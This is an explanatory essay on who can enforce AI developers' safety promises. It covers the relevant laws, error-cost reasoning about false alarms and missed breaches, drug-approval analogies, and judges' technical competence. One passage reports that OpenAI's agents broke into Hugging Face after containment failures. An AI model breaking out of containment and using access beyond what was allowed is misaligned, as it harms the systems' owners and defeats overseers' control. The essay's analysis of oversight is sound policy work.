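# Error and capture by outside enforcers of AI developers' safety promises

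## Who can make an AI developer keep its safety promises?

A safety promise is a public statement by an AI developer of what it will or won't do to limit the risks of its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors have made many such promises, including to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to add safeguards if the tests find any, and in some cases to stop work altogether. They made most of these promises voluntarily and can usually rewrite them. An outside enforcer is a person or body outside the company with the power to make it keep such a promise. Courts, regulators and state attorneys general can be outside enforcers, as can auditors if a law or a contract gives their findings force. Private plaintiffs can be too, including litigating advocates, which are nonprofits or other private groups that pursue a public cause by suing.

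Outside enforcers can help when companies break their promises, but they also make mistakes, and some come to serve interests other than the public's. How much good or harm they can do depends on their legal powers, which differ a lot between kinds of enforcer.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers collect their safety promises in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), each framework sets out how the company will judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and what the company will do if it could. Frameworks typically include capability thresholds,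 tests for whether a model has crossed them, and safeguards that each threshold triggers.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further once it assesses the model as having "critical" capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. OpenAI had to apply this promise in August 2026, after making a preliminary finding that Astra, an unreleased model, might be critical in cyber operations. It paused some of its training and evaluation, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that had opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, by September the company had designated Astra as critical but had not yet added the safeguards such a model requires to the framework.

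Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what counts as further development, exactly when the model became critical, and whether improvised safeguards are good enough. Under the framework, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice.

OpenAI can also change the text. A revision is a change that a developer makes, or asks to make, to a safety promise. There are good reasons to allow revisions, because the science of testing AI models is young and a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But developers can also have worse reasons for revising. Ayobami points to a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. Anthropic went further in 2026,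 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Ayobami also notes that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety document it had committed to publish alongside it, and nobody outside the company could compel it to do otherwise.

A promise of this kind matters most when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the developer has most reason to withdraw it. Competitors know this, so they can't safely rely on the promise and slow down themselves. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and described the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among them. He acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. But he included the voluntary commitments because they are what governs the most capable systems in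 practice, which is hard to dispute.

### Contract and negligence

The most familiar way to enforce a promise is to sue for breach of contract. For this or any other claim, a plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim before a court. In US federal courts, the plaintiff must generally show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Contract law also requires the plaintiff to be a party to the contract or someone the parties intended to benefit.

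A safety framework on a company's website is rarely an enforceable contract, because nobody gave anything in exchange for it and the company has usually said that it may change it. A member of the public therefore has almost no chance of enforcing it through contract law. A large customer or an investor is better placed, since it can insist on a safety promise in its own agreement with the developer. If the developer broke that promise, the customer or investor could claim damages or, where money would not be an adequate remedy, ask a court to order the developer to keep it. The developer could no longer change the promise alone, but the customer could waive it whenever it wanted, and the public would have no say.

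People whom a model injures can sue for negligence instead. They need no contract, but they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force here, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done and not only what companies commonly do. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none at the time, but the court still held the owner at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could cite a developer's framework, or a competitor's stricter one, as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

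If a company's cautious promise gives future plaintiffs a standard to hold it to, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. Kierans and colleagues instead expect thorough documentation to reduce the liability of responsible developers, and they cite aviation and nuclear power in support. Both effects seem plausible. In either case, the usual remedy in negligence law is damages after someone has been hurt, which is not much use against the catastrophes that the frameworks address.

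### Charity and company law

OpenAI is an unusual case because it began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity's beneficiaries are too numerous and scattered to enforce its purposes in court, so the law gives that job to the state's attorney general. Members of the public generally have no standing to do it themselves. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has similar powers over charities that do business or hold assets in his state.

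Both attorneys general used this position when OpenAI set out to restructure. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from the two offices, OpenAI instead kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In most such companies, including Anthropic, directors balance that purpose against the stockholders' returns. Under Delaware law, the public cannot sue over that balance, but stockholders can if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

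In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained stricter terms in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
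- The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a material cut in its own rights over the corporation, or a headquarters move out of California.
- The Attorney General may hire experts to review such transactions, at the nonprofit's expense.
- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

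Delaware's conditions are much the same. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both offices made their approval depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and kept the right to go to court over disputes.

OpenAI can't rewrite these promises alone, but they mostly settle who decides about safety and on what grounds, and leave open what is decided. Revising the Preparedness Framework does not trigger the 21 days' notice, so OpenAI could delete its promise to stop at critical capabilities without giving that notice. Its directors could defend the deletion as good for the mission. To prove otherwise, an attorney general would need evidence of what the directors had in mind.

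There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, could find no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. It also could not tell whether the committee had heard about a series of containment failures before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The group is a long-standing critic, but its complaint is largely about missing information, which the attorneys general are entitled to request.

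### Deception and unfair competition

A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be breaking consumer-protection law, even if no one signed a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and state attorneys general can do so under their own states' laws. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice. This excludes most people who object only that a developer is being reckless.

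The public enforcer can seek civil penalties and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction and the return of their money. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, combines a claim under this law with one of public nuisance, which concerns dangerous conduct rather than misleading words.

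An injunction is potentially the most powerful remedy, since a judge can use one to tell a developer how to run its tests. But the deception claim underneath it is narrow, because it only compares what a company said with what it was doing at the time. There is a good case against a developer that promises outside testing, skips it and keeps the promise on its website. If the developer instead announces in March that it will no longer use outside testers, and stops using them in April, there is very little to sue over unless someone had already paid in reliance on the earlier statement. Vague promises are also difficult to enforce, because a court will struggle to call "we take safety seriously" false.

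### Statutes that bind a developer to its own framework

California closed part of this gap in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. False statements made in good faith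 and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Advocates who litigate might try to base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of SB 53, but a court would have to decide whether the limit on who can sue blocks that too. Employees who work on the gravest risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and if the company retaliates, they can sue, seek an injunction and recover their legal fees. These whistleblower protections may matter more than the penalties, since companies can redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, and outsiders will often not know that a company has broken a promise.

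SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks without anyone's approval. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so developers will make the first judgement about which changes they have to explain.

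The law also lets the developer choose how demanding its framework is, and OpenAI's response suggests that this can lead to weaker commitments. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared this with the older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with third parties on testing, while in the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the old one also covers models used internally. The new framework also omits the promise to stop development at critical capabilities.

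If that comparison is right, OpenAI left its most important promise out of the document it wrote for the enforcer. The Attorney General could still argue that the Preparedness Framework also fits the statute's broad definition of a framework, or that OpenAI made misleading statements about it, but a clear duty would have been simpler to enforce.

New York has followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes from the version she had signed the previous December. From January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and follow them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the required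 frameworks are identical to California's, and New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. This could be the larger difference between the two states, because a standing regulator can define terms that California's law leaves undefined.

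The European Union's AI Act relies less on the developer's own promises. It covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can follow the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but a provider that writes itself a lenient framework must still meet the Act's requirements.

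The European Commission enforces these rules, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine those who break them. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies that build products on a provider's model can complain to the Commission, which decides whether to pursue the complaint. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

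### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Federal law had not overridden SB 53 as of early December 2026, despite attempts. The California law gives way by its own terms wherever federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could end it quickly. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or a court to do that.

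In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would replace them with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Under that draft, the federal government would be a much stronger enforcer than the states it displaced. November's midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, but think a federal standard could follow. Meanwhile, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House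 Accord of September 2026.

### What could go wrong

Each of these routes moves some safety decisions from the developer to an outsider. One worry is that the outsider will not be competent to make them. A San Francisco judge may one day have to decide whether a model had reached a critical level in cyber operations on a particular date, and even specialists with full access to the model might disagree about that.

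An enforcer can also be captured, which means it is steadily drawn away from the public's interest and towards that of a company, a campaign or a government in power. This can happen without corruption. The first item in California's agreement with OpenAI, ahead of every safety term, is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state. This shows that the Attorney General wanted things from OpenAI besides safety, though not that he went easy on the company.

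An enforcer might also block beneficial changes. Some revisions make people safer, for example by replacing a test that models have learned to recognise, or by moving staff from a useless precaution to a useful one. An enforcer who treats every departure from the old text as a breach will block these revisions along with harmful ones. California's legislators largely avoided this danger in SB 53 by letting developers revise their promises as they please, but this also lets a developer escape almost any promise by publicly abandoning it.

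## What mistakes can an enforcer make, and what do they cost?

An enforcer raises a false alarm when it punishes proper conduct or blocks a beneficial revision. It misses a breach when it lets a real violation or a harmful revision through. An enforcer could avoid every false alarm by never acting, and every missed breach by blocking everything, so in practice it has to accept some of each. How many it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lawyers and economists have argued about this for decades, mostly over antitrust, the law on monopolies and cartels.

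### Easterbrook's case for leniency

Easterbrook (1984) argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* that the legal system should minimise the total of three costs: the harm from bad practices that escape punishment; the loss of good practices that courts condemn or that firms give up for fear of a lawsuit; and the cost of running the system, including lawyers' fees, judges' time and the search for evidence.

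Easterbrook worried most about false alarms. A business that loses customers to a rival's new practice can sue, and the rival often can't explain why the practice works, even if it does. A judge who doesn't understand it may conclude that a ban is the safe choice. Easterbrook's example is tying, where a seller makes customers take one product to get another. Suppose that 5 percent of tying arrangements are harmful and that courts get 10 percent of cases wrong. Out of 1,000 arrangements, the courts would rightly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two thirds of the firms they punished would have done nothing wrong.

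Easterbrook suspected the true error rate was higher, because appeals courts had reversed 17.3 percent of civil antitrust cases in 1983. This is fairly weak evidence, since the losing side is more likely to appeal a doubtful case.

He also thought that false alarms last longer. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, its high prices will eventually attract competitors, but if the court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the precedent binds everyone else. Firms that face later lawsuits will deny using the practice instead of defending it, so judges rarely get a chance to reconsider. Easterbrook therefore wanted courts to lean towards tolerance. According to *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), this view of the two errors is now deeply embedded in antitrust.

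*Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis* accuses antitrust conservatives of biasing error-cost analysis, a neutral tool, by overstating how common and serious false alarms are and understating how common and serious missed breaches are. The tool does seem to be neutral, since Easterbrook's leniency comes mainly from his premises that most of the conduct in question is beneficial and that markets correct what courts miss.

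The premise about markets fits AI safety poorly. A developer that drops an expensive safeguard gains an advantage over its competitors, who may then drop theirs, so competition can make a missed breach worse. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product and so can't take their business elsewhere. If an enforcer wrongly blocks a developer's revision, the developer can at least appeal or return with better evidence. But some false alarms would do lasting damage here too, particularly if other developers concluded that they should promise less.

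### When should an enforcer block a revision?

The framework leads to a simple decision rule. Suppose an enforcer believes that a revision has a probability p of being harmful. Let B be the benefit that society loses if the enforcer blocks a good revision, and H the cost if it allows a harmful one. If the enforcer blocks the revision, its expected loss is (1 − p) × B. If it allows the revision, its expected loss is p × H. Blocking is therefore better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

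p > B / (B + H)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is roughly the standard American civil courts apply when they ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If H is nine times B, the threshold falls to 10 percent, so the enforcer should block even a revision it considers 85 percent likely to be beneficial.

Easterbrook's third cost has the opposite effect and raises the threshold for blocking a revision. If blocking also costs K in legal fees and staff time, the threshold becomes (B + K) / (B + H). If H is still nine times B and K is half of B, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 percent.

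Real enforcers can't observe these probabilities directly, so how accurate do they have to be? In an example with invented numbers and no process costs, developers propose 100 revisions, 70 beneficial and 30 harmful. An enforcer that correctly judges 80 percent of each kind blocks 24 harmful revisions and 14 beneficial ones. At 60 percent accuracy, it blocks 18 harmful revisions and 28 beneficial ones. The table compares the losses at these two accuracy levels with the losses from having no enforcer and from blocking every revision.

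| Enforcer | Harmful revisions blocked | Beneficial revisions blocked | Total loss if H = B | Total loss if H = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30B | 270B |
| 60% accurate | 18 | 28 | 40B | 136B |
| 80% accurate | 24 | 14 | 20B | 68B |
| Blocks everything | 30 | 70 | 70B | 70B |

The 60 percent enforcer is better than none only if 18H exceeds 28B, meaning that a harmful revision does more than about 1.56 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. For the 80 percent enforcer, that ratio only has to exceed about 0.58. If the stakes are roughly equal, the 60 percent enforcer does more harm than good, but if missing a harmful revision does nine times as much harm as blocking a beneficial one, the same enforcer cuts the total loss in half.

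The share of harmful revisions also matters a lot. If only 5 of the 100 were harmful, as in Easterbrook's tying example, the 80 percent enforcer would block 4 of them along with 19 beneficial ones, and H would have to be 4.75 times B to justify having the enforcer. The real share for safety frameworks is hard to estimate because outsiders often can't tell why a developer wants a revision.

If a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the bottom row of the table, blocking every revision is about half as bad as relying on the 60 percent enforcer and about as bad as relying on the 80 percent one. A poor judge's approval is only weak evidence that a revision is safe. The 60 percent enforcer lets 54 revisions through, of which 12 are harmful. That is 22 percent, well above the 10 percent threshold. The 80 percent enforcer lets 62 through, of which 6 are harmful, just under the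 threshold.

That doesn't make a total ban on revisions a good idea, because the example takes the 100 proposals as given, whereas developers would respond to the enforcer. A company that could never revise its promises would make very few. An accurate enforcer would discourage some harmful revisions before anyone proposed them, a benefit the table leaves out.

### Many possible plaintiffs

The example also has only one enforcer. If several private groups can sue, a developer that wants to make a beneficial revision has to avoid provoking a lawsuit from any of them.

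If n potential plaintiffs decide independently, and each has a probability q of wrongly suing over a beneficial revision, the chance of at least one suit is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 20 potential plaintiffs and a 5 percent chance of error for each, this comes to 64 percent, so the developer will probably be sued even though each potential plaintiff has good judgement.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) derived the same formula for a more general problem. They mostly discuss cases where any member of a group can take a risky step alone, such as a scientist who publishes a dangerous discovery against the wishes of colleagues. They point out that the mathematics is the same when any member can block something, like a country with a veto on the UN Security Council. In their model, everyone wants what is best for society and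 makes an honest, unbiased estimate with some random error, but the person with the most extreme estimate decides what happens. If a revision were modestly beneficial, with a value equal to the typical error in these estimates, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one of four potential objectors would object.

Plaintiffs are unlikely to be independent, because advocacy groups read the same reports, share lawyers and funders, and talk to each other. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful suit would fall back to 5 percent, although a mistake could then bring 20 suits at once. If they formed four blocs that each decided as one, the chance would be about 19 percent. Groups might instead divide up the work, with each challenging revisions that the others leave alone. This would make a wrongful suit more likely than the formula implies. In the extreme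 case, where no two groups made the same mistake, a wrongful suit would be certain.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position imagine being the most pessimistic member of the group, with everyone else in favour, and ask whether the objection still looks convincing. An advocate considering a lawsuit would then take seriously the fact that nobody else wants to sue. This test is probably unreliable, because an advocacy group may believe that the others have missed the problem, and sometimes the group will be right.

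A plaintiff must also win an injunction to stop the revision. If courts rejected four out of five wrongful suits, each plaintiff's chance of wrongly stopping the revision would drop from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded would be about 18 percent. The developer would still pay for its defence and might delay the revision during the litigation.

Plaintiffs can also often choose their court, which makes this screening less reliable. The Trump administration complained that it had to win every case against a policy to keep it in force, while its opponents needed to win only one. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counted 34 cases in which federal courts issued nationwide injunctions against the executive branch in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term.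 In *Trump v. CASA* in 2025, the Supreme Court limited injunctions that reach beyond the parties to a case, and a year later 14 of the 34 remained in effect. A similar limit would probably help an AI developer less, because a government can exempt a few plaintiffs from a policy, but a developer can't easily run different safety tests for the people who sued and everybody else.

Allowing more groups to sue also raises the chance that someone will catch a real breach. If each of 20 groups independently had a 10 percent chance of spotting a violation, the chance that at least one would spot it is 88 percent. A sole enforcer with the same 10 percent chance would miss nine violations out of ten. Limits on who may sue reduce both false alarms and correct ones, so their value depends on whether they mainly exclude groups with poor judgement.

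### Lessons from drug approval

So far the enforcer has weighed the two errors by their harm to society, but real regulators may weigh them by the blame they attract. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. If it delays a drug that would have saved people, those people die of their disease, and their families may never learn that the drug existed.

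The advocacy page *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official. He says his supervisor agreed that the evidence for one drug was compelling but refused to approve it quickly because of how that would look if anything went wrong. Miller contrasts this with the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the agency approved. The vaccine temporarily paralysed a small number of patients, and the press and Congress attacked everyone involved.

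Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, found a similar bias in the FDA's decisions. They describe it as a weight, w, on deaths a drug causes relative to deaths it prevents. Someone with a w of 1 wants only to maximise the chance of survival, so they would accept any drug that saves more people than it kills. With a w of 1.5, a drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 is only just acceptable. In terms of the decision rule, the regulator inflates H, so it blocks drugs that would save lives on balance.

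Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite drugs that reached American patients late, including Eloxatin, a cancer treatment that at least 29 other countries had approved before the United States did in 2002. But the delays shrank after activists drew attention to the patients they harmed, which changed the FDA's incentives. In October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA", and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. After 1997, half of new American drugs were approved in the United States before any other country, up from 28 percent before the 1992 law.

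The harm from one unsafe drug may have outweighed the gains from years of faster FDA approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster review saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the second figure relies on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Researchers who used patient records instead estimated that one withdrawn painkiller, Vioxx, caused at least 88,000 heart attacks. If 44 percent of them were fatal, as the same research suggests, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life, well above the estimated gain from faster review. But an FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and it isn't clear that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the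 market.

The FDA can be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others because it applies one threshold to diseases with very different stakes. The conventional threshold accepts a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this figure should be for 25 deadly diseases, weighing the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug with side effects against the harm from rejecting an effective one. The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone with an advanced case, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, where by this standard the FDA was too lenient.

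The FDA has moved some way towards this reasoning. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps 2.5 percent as the usual standard but describes an alternative in which a trial's success criteria minimise the expected loss from both errors. These criteria could take account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

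An AI regulator would face some of the same pressure. If it approved a revision and a disaster followed, everyone would know whom to blame, but nobody could identify an accident that a blocked revision would have prevented. Nuclear regulators had similar incentives. But AI developers are few, rich and well connected, so they don't need to organise a protest, as patients did in the 1980s, to draw attention to the harm from delays. They will be most eager to draw attention to delays that cost them money, which aren't necessarily the ones that make the public less safe. A regulator's failure to catch a breach will also go unnoticed if the weaker safeguard contributes to harm that nobody can trace back to it.

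### Does the risk of catastrophe settle the matter?

People who worry about AI causing a catastrophe may think this concern about false alarms is misplaced. They could say that blocking a useful revision is a nuisance, while a missed breach might kill millions of people and could never be undone. If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and an enforcer should block almost anything that looks slightly suspicious.

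This is a good argument against copying Easterbrook's leniency, since new competitors entering a market cannot undo a mass killing. The argument also applies well to revisions whose main benefit is to save the developer money. If OpenAI wanted to skip a round of dangerous-capability testing to release a model a month earlier, B would be the value of having the model for an extra month, and a small increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh it.

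It works much less well when the revision is supposed to improve safety, because a catastrophe can then appear on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a harmful revision would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, and a beneficial one would lower it by the same amount. H and B are then both one ten-thousandth of the harm from the catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, so the threshold is 50 percent however terrible it would be, and the enforcer has to work out which way the revision moves the risk. Cancer patients are in a similar position, because a fatal disease makes a bad drug less worrying and the lack of a good one more worrying.

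Developers know this too, so they will describe their revisions as safety improvements whenever they can. An enforcer might reasonably demand stronger evidence when the supposed improvement also saves the company a lot of money.

Whether a harm can be reversed matters separately from its size. Viscusi and Zeckhauser show why with an example of a patient who needs treatment in two periods. An established treatment works half the time. A new one has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so it also works half the time on average. In a single period the two are equally good. Over two periods, the patient should start with the new treatment, keep it if it works and switch if it doesn't. This gives about 1.08 healthy periods on average, compared with 1 for the established treatment, because the patient learns from the first attempt.

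By the same logic, an enforcer should be more willing to allow an uncertain revision if the developer can reverse it and will notice if it goes wrong. For example, the enforcer could let a developer run a new monitoring system alongside the old one for three months. It should be more cautious about letting a developer publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall the copies. A temporary block may also be reversible, so an enforcer that is very unsure could order a short delay and collect more evidence. But a delay prolongs the risk if the existing safeguard is failing.

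### Punishing only broken pledges

An enforcer also has to decide whether to punish every developer that behaves recklessly or only those that break a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compared these approaches in a mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may destroy all its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies of those who do better, and Han and colleagues calculate which strategies become common.

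The results depend on the probability of disaster. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, there are three zones:

- Below about 33 percent, developers race unsafely, and they are collectively better off for it.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but each is tempted to race.
- Above about 78 percent, they work safely without any enforcement.

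In the model, only the middle-risk zone needs an enforcer. Sanctions slow the offender down, so applying them to all unsafe work can also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the model treats it as beneficial. The enforcer could avoid this if it knew the probability of disaster in advance, but it usually won't know that for a new technology.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both competitors make it, and only those who pledge and then cheat face sanctions. This produced roughly the desired behaviour in all three zones, whether the other developer or an outside institution punished the cheats. In the low-risk zone, developers openly declined to pledge and raced. In the middle zone, declining brought little advantage, because developers willing to pledge worked safely only if their competitor also pledged, and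 otherwise raced. Some cheating persisted when sanctions were weak.

This gives some support for enforcing promises instead of dictating conduct, since the enforcer doesn't need to know how dangerous the technology is. But the model assumes away most of the errors in this section. Its enforcer always recognises a broken pledge and never punishes an innocent developer, and nobody needs to revise a pledge. Its pledges are also mutual, while companies made most of the promises in safety frameworks alone, so a developer that refuses to promise anything doesn't automatically release its competitors from their promises.

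The biggest problem is that the model leaves out harm to the public. A disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's winnings, which is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can come out as acceptable. If the public's losses were included, the low-risk zone would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing. An enforcer that punished only broken pledges would then leave alone developers that had refused to make any, however dangerous their work was to everyone else.

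## Do judges and regulators know enough to judge AI safety?

An enforcer that is right 80 percent of the time does far more good than one that is right 60 percent of the time, so it matters a lot whether judges and regulators can answer technical questions about AI. In a dispute over a safety framework, they might have to decide whether the developer tested a model properly, whether the model crossed a capability threshold, or whether the safeguards were good enough.

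Specialists disagree about how to interpret tests of AI models and their safeguards. When a model fails a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it bad instructions or the wrong tools. When a model passes, a real attacker might still get stuck at a laboratory step that the test left out. If a developer tries 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and the safeguards block every attempt, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, about 10,000 out of a million attempts would succeed. Real attackers will also try things that the developer didn't think of.

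Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that a developer's safety claims rest on choices as well as findings. Someone has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers make these choices themselves and don't have to disclose that they have made them. Two competent people can therefore disagree about the same results without either having made a mistake.

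An enforcer needs to know enough to tell a reasonable choice from an unreasonable one, which takes less knowledge than making the choice would. American judges have argued for fifty years about whether they know enough to do even that.

### Bazelon against Leventhal

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous, but people also took it in from food and paint, and nobody had shown that exhaust fumes alone made anyone ill. In one experiment the EPA relied on, volunteer prisoners' blood lead almost doubled in 18 weeks while they lived in a chamber with very high levels of lead in the air. The manufacturers replied that even these men's blood lead had stayed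 below the level at which doctors started to worry. Several other federal departments told the EPA that its evidence was too weak.

A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington first reviewed the studies and struck down the rule. The full court then reviewed the same studies and upheld it by five votes to four.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but objected to judges weighing scientific studies. He wrote that review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable", because judges with opposing views would each reach a plausible but simplistic reading. He wanted courts to police procedure instead, by making agencies disclose their evidence and reasoning so that scientists and the public could find mistakes.

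Judge Harold Leventhal, who was also in the majority, replied that a judge who refuses to look at the evidence can't tell whether an agency acted rationally, and so only lends the court's authority to a decision nobody has checked. Leventhal thought judges could learn enough for this limited purpose, as they already did in patent cases. He also thought they should uphold a rational decision even when they would have decided differently. "Restraint, yes, abdication, no," he wrote. An account published by the D.C. Bar calls their exchange "the debate of the decade".

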